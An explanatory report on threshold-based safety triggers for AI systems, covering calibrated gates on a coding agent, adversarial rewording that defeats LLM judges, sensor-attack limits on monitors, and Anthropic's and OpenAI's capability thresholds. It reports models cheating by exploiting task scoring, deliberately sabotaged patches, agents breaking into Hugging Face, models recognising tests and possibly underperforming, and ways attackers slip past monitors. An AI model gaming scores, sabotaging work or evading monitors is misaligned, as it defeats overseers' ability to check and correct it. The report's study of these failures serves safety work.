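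In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) used this method to control a coding agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the experimenters told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch in ten calls. The system penalised patches whose ratings differed from those of the least ambitious patch, and adjusted the penalty's weight by the rule above.

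With a 5% target for sabotage, the system chose a sabotaged patch for 5.0% of problems and solved 14.3%. Always choosing the least ambitious patch solved 12.0% of problems with no sabotage, while always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0% but sabotaged 55.0%. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% midway through a run, the rate at which the system chose them stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target. In a text adventure game with a 5% target, the rate of ethical violations was 6.2% over 100 steps, which the bound allows in so short a run.

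The experimenters knew which patches they had sabotaged, but the sender of a leaked email may never learn of the leak. Overman and Bayati prove that late reports and random reporting errors do little harm in the long run, but undiscovered leaks bias the reported rate downward. If people discover only half of the leaks, the rule keeps discovered leaks to 5% of actions while the true rate can be 10%.

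The average also includes harmless actions. If only 1% of proposed actions are dangerous, a gate that allows everything already meets a 5% target, so the rule gradually raises θ until the gate blocks nothing. After 1,000 steps without a miss, θ in the example would be 5.5, and it would take 48 misses to bring it back into the range of the scores. Capping θ prevents this and leaves the bound intact, because a cap can only make the gate stricter. But the bound does not limit the risk of the next action, and the rule tightens the gate only after a miss. Overman and Bayati therefore describe their method as poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend separate monitoring of individual actions.

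## When an adversary influences the measurement

Calibration and safety margins rely on errors occurring at some rate. With θ at 87.6 °C, the delivery robot's trigger misses one reading in a thousand when the motor is at 100 °C. An attacker who can overwrite the readings can make the trigger miss every time by reporting 87.5 °C whenever the motor overheats.

An engineer can't use past readings to predict how often an attacker will falsify new ones, because the attacker may do nothing for a year and then falsify the only ten minutes that matter. The attacker also chooses the size of the error. A reading of 20 °C from a working motor would look suspicious, but 87.5 °C would look normal for a motor under heavy load. Averaging sixteen readings doesn't help if the attacker writes all sixteen, and lowering θ doesn't help because the attacker can report a lower number.

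Repeatable scores can make an attack easier. If a judge always gives the same email the same score, an attacker with a copy of the judge can reword an email until it scores 0.49 against a threshold θ of 0.5, then send it knowing it will pass. The attacker may be the monitored model itself, if it behaves differently when tested.

A margin can cover an attack only if there is a limit to how far the attacker can shift the readings. Suppose the attacker can't overwrite readings but can lower them by at most 5 °C by holding a cold pack against the motor's casing. The engineer can treat this as a bias and lower θ from 87.6 to 82.6 °C.

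### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature shows which sensor sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the reading reflects the hazard. With the cold pack in place, the sensor measures the casing temperature correctly and signs the result, but the software then underestimates the temperature of the windings.

Al-Eryani makes the same point about mobile networks. A phone can accurately report a radio condition that its owner created on purpose, and the report will pass every cryptographic check.

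An attacker can also change the hazard itself, for example by using many phones to put real load on a network. The monitor's readings are then accurate, so the outcome depends on the fallback. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the system stayed safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5, when the monitor still fired correctly but the fallback couldn't handle the load. His theorems are about a different attacker, who can write any values on a limited number of channels (separate streams of readings).

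### Small increases in misses add up

For a gate with a judge, Ray assumes an attacker who knows the judge and θ. The attacker can change the text the judge reads without changing the proposed action or its effect. These changes must stay within a budget, such as a maximum number of inserted tokens. The attacker's power, η, is the largest increase in the miss rate per dangerous step that any permitted change can cause at any threshold.

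Suppose a developer calibrates a gate on cases without attacks, so that at most a share δ of tasks with H steps are unsafe. Ray's Theorem 5 says that under attack the risk is at most

δ + Hη,

or 1 if the sum is larger. The proof extends the earlier argument about whole tasks. Calibration holds the miss rate per step to δ/H on average, and the attack raises it to at most δ/H + η. Adding up the chances over H steps gives δ + Hη.

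With δ = 0.05, H = 10 and η = 0.02, the limit is 0.05 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.25. An attacker who adds two percentage points to the miss rate per step may therefore make the risk per task five times as high. The real risk can come close to this limit. If all ten steps are dangerous and the gate misses each one independently with probability 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025, at least one gets through in about 22% of tasks (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

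The developer can compensate by calibrating each step to δ/H − η instead of δ/H, but only if η is below δ/H, which is 0.005 here. If η is 0.002, the target becomes 0.003, and the developer needs at least 333 dangerous cases instead of 199. If η is 0.02, the target would be negative, so the developer has to block everything.

The guarantee also requires η to be a proven upper limit on the effect of any change within the attacker's budget. A developer who tries a hundred attacks learns only that η is probably at least as large as the largest effect they produced. For a language model that reads free text, proving an upper limit is much harder than finding an attack.

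### One rewording against eleven judges

Ray tested how far a single rewording, chosen in advance and not adapted to any judge, could raise the miss rate. Ray kept θ at 0.5 and applied the rewording to all 35 attacker goals from the earlier comparison of judges, without changing the substance of any goal.

For 8 of the 11 judges, the miss rate was 20 to 60 percentage points higher on the reworded goals than on the original ones. Gemma-2-9B, for example, missed 23% of the original goals and 80% of the reworded ones. Of the other three judges, one missed slightly more and two Claude models missed slightly fewer, but all three changes could be due to chance.

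Even an increase of 0.2 is forty times the 0.005 that the ten-step example allows. An attacker who can try many rewordings should do at least as well as one who uses a single fixed rewording. However, the test covers only one threshold, and a calibrated gate might have a lower θ that the reworded goals could still reach.

A smaller test suggests that calibration doesn't solve the problem. Ray calibrated the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge to a 10% miss target on the set of 60 labelled tool calls. It missed 3.7% of ordinary violations but 88.9% of violations with the strongest of several rewordings. This second figure overstates the effect of a typical rewording, but a real attacker would also pick the strongest one.

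If attackers can reword a violation so that it scores as low as harmless actions, a gate that sees only the score can avoid misses only by blocking both. For example, if attackers can give a dangerous email any score from 0 to 0.4, and 90% of harmless emails score in that range, the gate must block at least 90% of harmless emails to catch every dangerous one.

### Three sensors and one liar

A system with several sensors can check them against each other. If one sensor reports that the motor is at 80 °C and another reports 110 °C, the monitor can detect an error but can't tell which reading is wrong. A third sensor makes it possible to identify the correct temperature, provided that at most one sensor is compromised and the others read exactly. Two of the three must then agree, and at least one of those two is uncompromised, so their shared reading is correct.

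If an adversary controls two of the three sensors, it can make both read 80 °C and outvote the third. It takes five sensors to withstand two compromised ones, and in general 2q + 1 identical sensors to withstand q.

Al-Eryani's condition extends this to sensors that measure different things. A monitor with q corrupted channels can be trusted to switch correctly only if the safety-relevant output can still be recovered after any 2q channels are removed. With three identical sensors and q = 1, removing two leaves one, which is enough.

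Counting sensors isn't sufficient in general, because physics connects their readings. A series of positions reveals a robot's speed, for example, even if the speedometer is broken. Al-Eryani models the system as

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, yₖ = Cxₖ + aₖ,

where x is the state, u the controller's command, y the readings and a the attacker's error, which can be nonzero on at most q channels. The safety-relevant output is Gx, where the matrix G picks out the parts of the state that determine the hazard. Now remove any 2q channels, and let z be a difference between two states that never shows up in the remaining readings. The condition requires Gz = 0, so that two states which the remaining channels can't distinguish are always equally dangerous.

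Earlier work on sensor attacks established the 2q rule for recovering the full state. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) had already used the weaker requirement on the safety output as one of several conditions that together make safe control possible. Al-Eryani applies this weaker requirement to the Simplex switch and argues that it is necessary as well as sufficient.

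### A safe and an unsafe course with identical readings

The two motor sensors show why the condition is necessary. At most one of them is reporting falsified values, but the same readings fit two different situations.

| What is really happening | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The motor is at 80 °C and sensor 2 is lying | 80 °C | 110 °C |
| The motor is at 110 °C and sensor 1 is lying | 80 °C | 110 °C |

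The general argument has the same form. If the condition fails, the system has a possible safe course and a possible unsafe course whose honest readings differ on only 2q channels. These channels split into two groups of q, called A and B.

- If the system is on the unsafe course, an attacker who controls A can make it show the readings of the safe course. B honestly shows the readings of the unsafe one.
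- If the system is on the safe course, an attacker who controls B can make it show the readings of the unsafe course. A honestly shows the readings of the safe one.

All other channels show the same values in both situations, so the monitor receives identical readings at every step and must respond the same way. It either fires in both situations and interrupts a safe system, or fires in neither and misses the danger on the unsafe course. A better detector or a faster computer can't help, because the readings contain no difference to detect. The attacker needs only half of the 2q channels, because the readings don't show which half is false.

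The condition is also sufficient when there is no noise. If two states each fit the readings with at most q corrupted channels, they must give the same readings on all but at most 2q channels. By the condition, they are then equally dangerous. The monitor can therefore determine the true hazard, and the usual Simplex argument applies.

The proof also assumes that the switch acts without delay, that the attacker keeps to the same channels throughout, and that the untrusted controller can steer the system onto the unsafe course. In one of Al-Eryani's simulated networks, the controller could do this only with three or more actuators.

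### How many channels one network could lose

Al-Eryani calculated how many corrupted channels a model of a mobile network can tolerate. The model has six cells in a ring, and when one cell sheds load, its neighbours receive it. Six channels carry estimates derived from phones, and the other channels come from two or more counters inside the base stations.

| Safety-relevant output | Counters | Channels that may be corrupt | Tolerable number |
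|---|---|---|---|
| Load of every cell | 2 | Any | 1 |
| Load of one particular cell | 2 | Any | 2 |
| Total load | 2 | Any | 3 |
| Load of every cell | 3 | Any | 2 |
| Load of every cell | 3 | Only those derived from phones | 6 |

Monitoring only the safety-relevant output raised the number from one to two or three, but it also narrows what the monitor protects. For example, a monitor of total load won't detect one overloaded cell if the other cells are quiet. Narrowing the output also doesn't always raise the number, which stayed at one when the operator cared about three alternating cells.

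With three counters that the attacker can't influence, the number of corrupt channels the monitor can tolerate rises from two to six, which is every phone-derived channel. The three counters alone determine the load of every cell, so the monitor can ignore the phones. This requires knowing which channels are trustworthy. If any channel might be corrupt, including the counters, the monitor can tolerate only two corrupt channels.

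Narrowing the output to total load raised the tolerable number in 78% of 32 simulated networks, but in none of those whose cells formed a one-way chain. The gain therefore depends on the network, and the figures for the six-cell ring are not a guide to other systems.

### Noise and errors in the model

The condition is equivalent to a safe switch, assuming no measurement noise. With noise, a dangerous difference may appear in the remaining readings but be too faint to notice.

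Al-Eryani measures this with a margin γ, the smallest signal that a difference of size 1 in the safety output produces on the remaining channels. If the total noise over the monitor's observation window is at most v, two states that fit the readings can differ in the safety output by at most 2v/γ. In his example, γ is 0.913, the learned controller may run up to a load of 0.20, and the monitor fires above 0.30, so the difference must stay within 0.10. The bound is about 0.07 for v = 0.03, which is acceptable, but about 0.22 for v = 0.1, so the monitor might fire needlessly.

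The calculated number of corrupted channels that a system can tolerate is also very sensitive to errors in the system model. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the simulated network, with an error of only about 0.14% in the matrix A. This error raised the calculated number from one to three, although the network could still tolerate only one corrupted channel.

The error arises because the ring is symmetric, so some differences between states do not show up at all on the remaining channels. A slight inaccuracy in the fitted model breaks the symmetry, and the calculation then treats a margin below 0.001 as a usable signal. Requiring a margin of at least 0.001 brought the calculated number of tolerable corrupted channels back to one. An operator who relied on the uncorrected figure would expect the monitor to withstand three corrupted channels, when two could defeat it.

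An attacker needs an accurate model too. The attack left a detectable trace in 92% of trials when the attacker's model had a 1% error, and in 76% when the error was 0.5%. This gives the defender some protection, but an attacker who can record the system for long enough may be able to improve the model.

Al-Eryani's paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026. It uses a simplified linear model of a network, and its code is not yet public. The core argument is easier to trust than the numerical results, because anyone can check its construction of identical readings, which agrees with earlier work on sensor attacks.

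### Safety or availability

When the condition fails, the readings may fit several states, some safe and some unsafe. A monitor that picks one of them can pick wrongly. It can avoid misses by firing whenever any state that fits the readings is dangerous:

max h(x) ≥ θ, over all states x consistent with the readings.

Without noise, the true state is always one of these, so the maximum is never below the true hazard. The same holds with noise if the monitor allows for the largest possible noise. With the two motor sensors at 80 and 110 °C, this rule cuts the power. An attacker who controls one sensor can no longer hide an overheating motor, but can stop the robot at any time by making that sensor report 110 °C.

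Al-Eryani ran five monitors against one attack on the simulated network. A cell was overloaded at a load of 1.

| Monitor's rule | Highest load | Fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the consistent state that suits the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Use an ordinary best-fit estimate | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Fire when the consistent states disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Fire when any consistent state is dangerous | 0.58 | Step 13 |
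| The same, but without updating old estimates | 18.5 | Step 18 |

Firing when any consistent state was dangerous kept the network safe and let the learned controller run eight steps longer than firing at any disagreement did. The failure in the last row was due to delay, because the monitor works out the state at the start of its observation window and has to project it forward to the present. The ordinary estimate survived this attack, but the attack wasn't designed against it, so the result doesn't show that the estimate is safe in general.

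As with missing readings, whether to accept the shutdowns depends on the fallback. If the fallback makes a car brake hard on a motorway, an attacker who triggers it can still cause an accident, but of a different kind.

A controller that can adjust its commands may not need to shut down. Tan and colleagues' 2024 method finds every state that fits the readings, then considers only commands that are safe in all of those states and picks the one closest to the intended command. In a simulation, a vehicle had two sensors for each of its two position coordinates and two speeds, and an attacker controlled three of the eight sensors. The readings fitted four states, and the controller couldn't tell which was real, but it kept the vehicle within its limits in all four.

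Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, added an allowance for bounded noise and tested the method on a real drone. Each possible state becomes a small region, and the command must be safe throughout every region. When no such command exists, the drone receives a zero-velocity command, which is a reasonable fallback for a drone that only has to stay inside a fence. The theorem assumes that a safe command always exists, which the team says is generally hard to verify.

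Finding the possible states can also take too long. A direct search must check every combination of sensors that might be uncompromised. With 8 sensors, 3 of them compromised, there are 56 combinations, but with 40 sensors, 15 of them compromised, there are about 40 billion. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents a faster method for linear systems.

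### Defences

Independent channels help only if one attack can't corrupt many of them at once. Two judges with independent errors together miss far fewer dangerous emails than either does alone, but an attacker who finds a wording that both miss can use it every time and raise the miss rate to 100%. Ray's single rewording affected eight judges from several companies, so a panel of judges reading the same text is much weaker than a set of independent sensors.

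Al-Eryani demonstrated a similar weakness in a monitor that rates AI agents by how well their reports agree. The attack fed false readings to five agents, which honestly reported what they inferred. The load rose to 35 times the limit, but no agent's trust score fell below 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a single agent gave a wrong report, the monitor cut that agent's score to 0.02. It could detect one agent that disagreed with the rest, but not a falsehood they all shared. Because the monitor read only the agents' messages, it could tolerate no corrupted channels.

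Checking each sensor for unusual statistics has a similar limit. Tan and colleagues note in their work on drones that an attacker can replay earlier readings, which look normal because they were normal when recorded.

Trusted sensors are a stronger defence, because they provide information that the attacker can't change. Their number and position both matter. In the six-cell ring, two trusted counters in neighbouring cells let the monitor tolerate two corrupted channels, while two on opposite sides let it tolerate only one. Al-Eryani warns that another network could give the opposite result, so an operator has to calculate the best positions for each network.

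A monitor can also use a reading that an attacker can move only slightly, by treating the effect as extra noise. In one version of the network, the monitor could tolerate a shift of up to about 0.13 on every phone-derived channel, on a scale where 1 is an overload. An operator might limit the shift by capping how much any one phone contributes to an average.

For software agents, the closest equivalent to a trusted sensor is a record that the agent and the senders of its input can't edit, such as the bank's own list of completed transfers. A gate that checks the daily cap against that list ignores the request's wording, so rewording can't change its decision. Ray therefore recommends exact rules wherever a policy depends on facts that a program can check. An attacker would have to falsify the list or the clock, or find a way to get the money that bypasses the gate.

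Exact rules can also replace a judge when the policy is not exact, though this causes more false alarms. For example, the gate could block every email to a recipient outside the approved list, without checking whether it contains private data. In the earlier example of 1,000 such emails, this would stop all 50 that contain private data, however an attacker worded them, along with all 950 harmless ones. A narrower rule could block only attachments from the customer database. It would stop fewer harmless emails, but it would miss private data that someone typed into the message.

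## Capability and compute thresholds that trigger safeguards

Companies and lawmakers also apply threshold triggers to whole AI models. A developer tests a new model for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, and adds safeguards if the model reaches a level that the developer described in advance. The hazard is the capability, the score is the test result, and θ is the written description of that level.

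| Link | Gate on an email assistant | Developer's capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A judge scores every email | Staff choose tests, run them and weigh the results with experts' opinions |
| Comparison | A program checks whether s ≥ θ | Executives decide whether the evidence fits a paragraph of text |
| Intervention | The gate blocks the email at once | Staff build and switch on safeguards, which can take weeks |
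| Change of θ | A programmer edits a number | The company rewrites the paragraph |

Software could enforce every link in the middle column, but those in the last column depend on judgement. A threshold rule at least guarantees that the same score always gets the same decision. The links in the last column lack that guarantee, because two careful committees could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model fits the description.

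### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and amends version 3.0, the thorough rewrite from February. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of its policy.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
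| What a crossing requires | Protections, safety projects or published reports, depending on the threshold | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development as well |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees | A safety committee of the board |

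The policies don't cover the same hazards. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, which the blogger thezvi calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. OpenAI has one, but according to The Decoder, it treats a model's ability to underperform on purpose as a research subject rather than a capability with a threshold.

Where the hazards overlap, θ can differ widely. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a case in which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose AI tools tripled its rate of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but not this OpenAI criterion.

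Anthropic's doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, their combined effect is 9× at the normal rate and 81× at double the rate. Doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on things like computing power.

Other thresholds are less precise. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but it doesn't quantify "significantly". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's text, calls the High threshold for cyber vague and objects that it requires a model to automate attacks. A model might make human attackers far more dangerous well before it could carry out attacks alone, and even careful testing against an automation threshold would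 miss that.

### Commitments that the developers removed

Crossing a threshold could stop development under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this commitment.

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also changed its promise of security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model into a recommendation for the whole industry. It dropped a lower research threshold, defined as a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. With that threshold went the duty to make a case, once a model reached it, that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic kept the protections already in place.

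Anthropic's main reason is competition. If one company pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Williams and Freund describe another reason, which bears directly on measurement. Declaring that a threshold had been crossed could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Unlike a thermometer, a committee can be influenced by the consequences of a high result and may look harder for reasons to doubt it.

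The two analysts accept much of this reasoning, but they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and offer nothing in return. The second version of the old commitment had a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but some critics had read the commitment as unconditional and feel misled. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that when Nathan Calvin, another critic, included the lost commitment in a list of complaints, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei replied by citing costly decisions that the company had made for safety.

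Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a model past the research threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk. Both require Anthropic to assess its competitors, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to do so. It may still choose to pause in other cases.

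OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treats mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, is unconvinced and points to OpenAI's own earlier Critical threshold, which described content able to persuade almost anyone to act against their interests, a harm that would seem severe enough to fit. The revised framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so both companies' thresholds now depend partly on what others do.

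### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks got its first full test in August 2026. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Results for a new model, Astra, followed.

| Date | OpenAI's judgement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical capability | Public warning |
| 18 August | Astra "may meet" the threshold | Work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment |
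| 1 September | Astra meets the threshold | Stronger safeguards required during development and before release |
| 3 September | The same | Release, with limits on cyber capabilities |

OpenAI based the first judgement on several days of internal tests and on experts' assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had preliminary evidence of a threshold crossing by the time it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then ran more evaluations and designated Astra the first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing each step.

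Acting when a company "cannot rule out" a crossing builds in a safety margin. Suppose evaluators could measure cyber capability to within 20 points on a scale where the threshold is 100. A company that acts when it can't rule out a crossing would act at an estimate of 80, while one that waits until it believes the model has crossed would act at 100. The drift monitor similarly compared an upper bound with its limit. OpenAI's warning came 25 days before the designation. Since a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, waiting for certainty would have left it without extra protection for most of that time.

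OpenAI describes its margin in words and doesn't state its size, so nobody outside the company can check how strong the evidence must be before it would rule out a threshold crossing. An engineer, by contrast, can check whether a margin of 12.4 °C is enough for a motor. If evaluators have only easy tests, the uncertainty has no upper limit, and they can never rule out a crossing.

Crossing a threshold also didn't prevent Astra's deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's most capable broadly deployed model and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. It had also paused some frontier training, including work on Astra, while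 it strengthened its controls.

The intervention therefore consists mostly of smaller triggers, which also produce misses and false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that the limits will block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix weaknesses in their systems. It also believes that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it bases this on its own testing after the break-in.

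A developer's capacity to respond when a model crosses a threshold can also change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A day later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model had to pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release, and OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra.

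### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic has found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models have crossed its research threshold. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old, lower threshold, but acknowledged that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. By August, its best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A test is saturated when a model solves nearly every task, so the result gives no upper limit on the model's ability.

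Anthropic can also look for the capability's effect, which is faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, that scores on a combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

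The doubling that Anthropic's policy describes lies inside that interval. A trigger based on the best estimate would not fire, because 1.9 is below 2. A trigger designed to fire whenever a crossing couldn't be ruled out would do so, because the interval extends to 2.8. Users of Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the policy's threshold concerns the pace of progress, so the figure doesn't establish whether the threshold has been crossed.

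In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying she thought "dramatic acceleration" had probably begun.

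A few days later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this filing with the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner argues that both can be true because one judgement concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. This makes the trigger predictive, and the forecast can be wrong in either direction.

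Anthropic changed the wording of θ while it was measuring. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research but other causes slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant rate doesn't suggest. The change is defensible, but it means that AI can contribute a lot to progress without the threshold being met.

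Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR had wide access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as protecting commercial secrets and keeping other developers from copying what speeds the work up. METR also thought the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

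The declared crossing calls for ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work with AI analysis of them, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and published reports, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. Outside review also becomes compulsory if a risk report on such models has significant redactions. Because this requirement applies only after the company declares a crossing, it can't catch a crossing that the company wrongly fails to declare. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review earlier, which partly makes up for this.

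### Three readings from one test

METR's evaluation of another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in a way that more data of the same kind would not fix. METR usually estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its staff give the model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each takes a skilled person.

Sol often cheated, for example by exploiting the way a task was scored instead of doing the work. METR (2026) carried out the evaluation before the model's release, and its estimates in June depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

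| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | A threshold of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | Not crossed |
| In between | 71 hours | Crossed |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Crossed |

The 40-hour threshold is invented, but any threshold between 11.3 and 270 hours would have the same problem. All three rows use the same model and the same attempts.

None of the treatments is plainly right, because an attempt that cheats doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may understate ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. The better choice also depends on the hazard. A cheating attempt doesn't help show whether a model can finish a month of engineering, but finding a hole in the scoring software is some evidence of the skills needed for cyberattacks.

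A safety margin is not a practical fix for this measurement, because the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. A developer who used the strict count would have to lower θ from 40 hours to about 1.7 to allow for an error that large, and the trigger would then fire on models far below the level of concern. METR did not regard its June figures as robust. A written rule on cheating, fixed before the test, would make the score repeatable but would not make it a good measure of the hazard.

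### Models that recognise tests, and tests that ask too little

Capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, because a model can easily fail to show an ability it has but usually can't show one it lacks unless it cheats or has seen the answers.

Evaluations usually underestimate a capability because of weak elicitation, meaning that testers did not draw it out with good instructions, tools and repeated attempts, as a determined user would. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including asking the model to reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low.

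When the threshold is a success rate, the number of attempts allowed can have a large effect on whether it is crossed. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 20% of attempts and the threshold is 50%. A test with one attempt per task gives a score of 20%, which does not trigger the safeguard. But if an attacker can make ten independent attempts and easily tell which one worked, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The single-attempt score is accurate but understates what this attacker can do.

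Anthropic's first policy allowed for such errors with a numerical margin: evaluations were meant to give warning before a model came within a factor of six, in effective computing power, of a dangerous level. In one area, the tests were never designed to establish that buffer. The second version replaced it with informal estimates, because Anthropic considered the science too immature to determine the right size. That was probably an honest description of the field, but the change removed the only part of the margin that an outsider could have checked.

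A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately score worse. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR found written reasoning in which the model noted that it was probably being tested. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review that reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating, but based on it METR thought the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to questions about the model's training and testing made METR more confident in this judgement.

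That check depends on the reasoning being honest and complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes, and the scaling policy acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A model that recognises the tests can lower every score at once, so this problem resembles an attack on the readings more than random noise, and repeating the same test doesn't reduce it. Evidence from real use helps because it involves no test for the model to recognise, but it is available only after deployment.

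### Training compute as a trigger

Lawmakers have avoided most of these problems by counting training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

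For a common type of language model, a good estimate of the total is

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit of 10²⁵. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit. A developer can also estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they reach. About 2,900 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of that speed, also perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations. At 45%, they would exceed the limit.

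The compute estimate also has error. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers choose their estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate within 30%. A model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit of 10²⁵. To be sure of catching every crossing, a developer would act from about 7.7 × 10²⁴, the limit divided by 1.3. This correction is small compared with METR's factor of 24.

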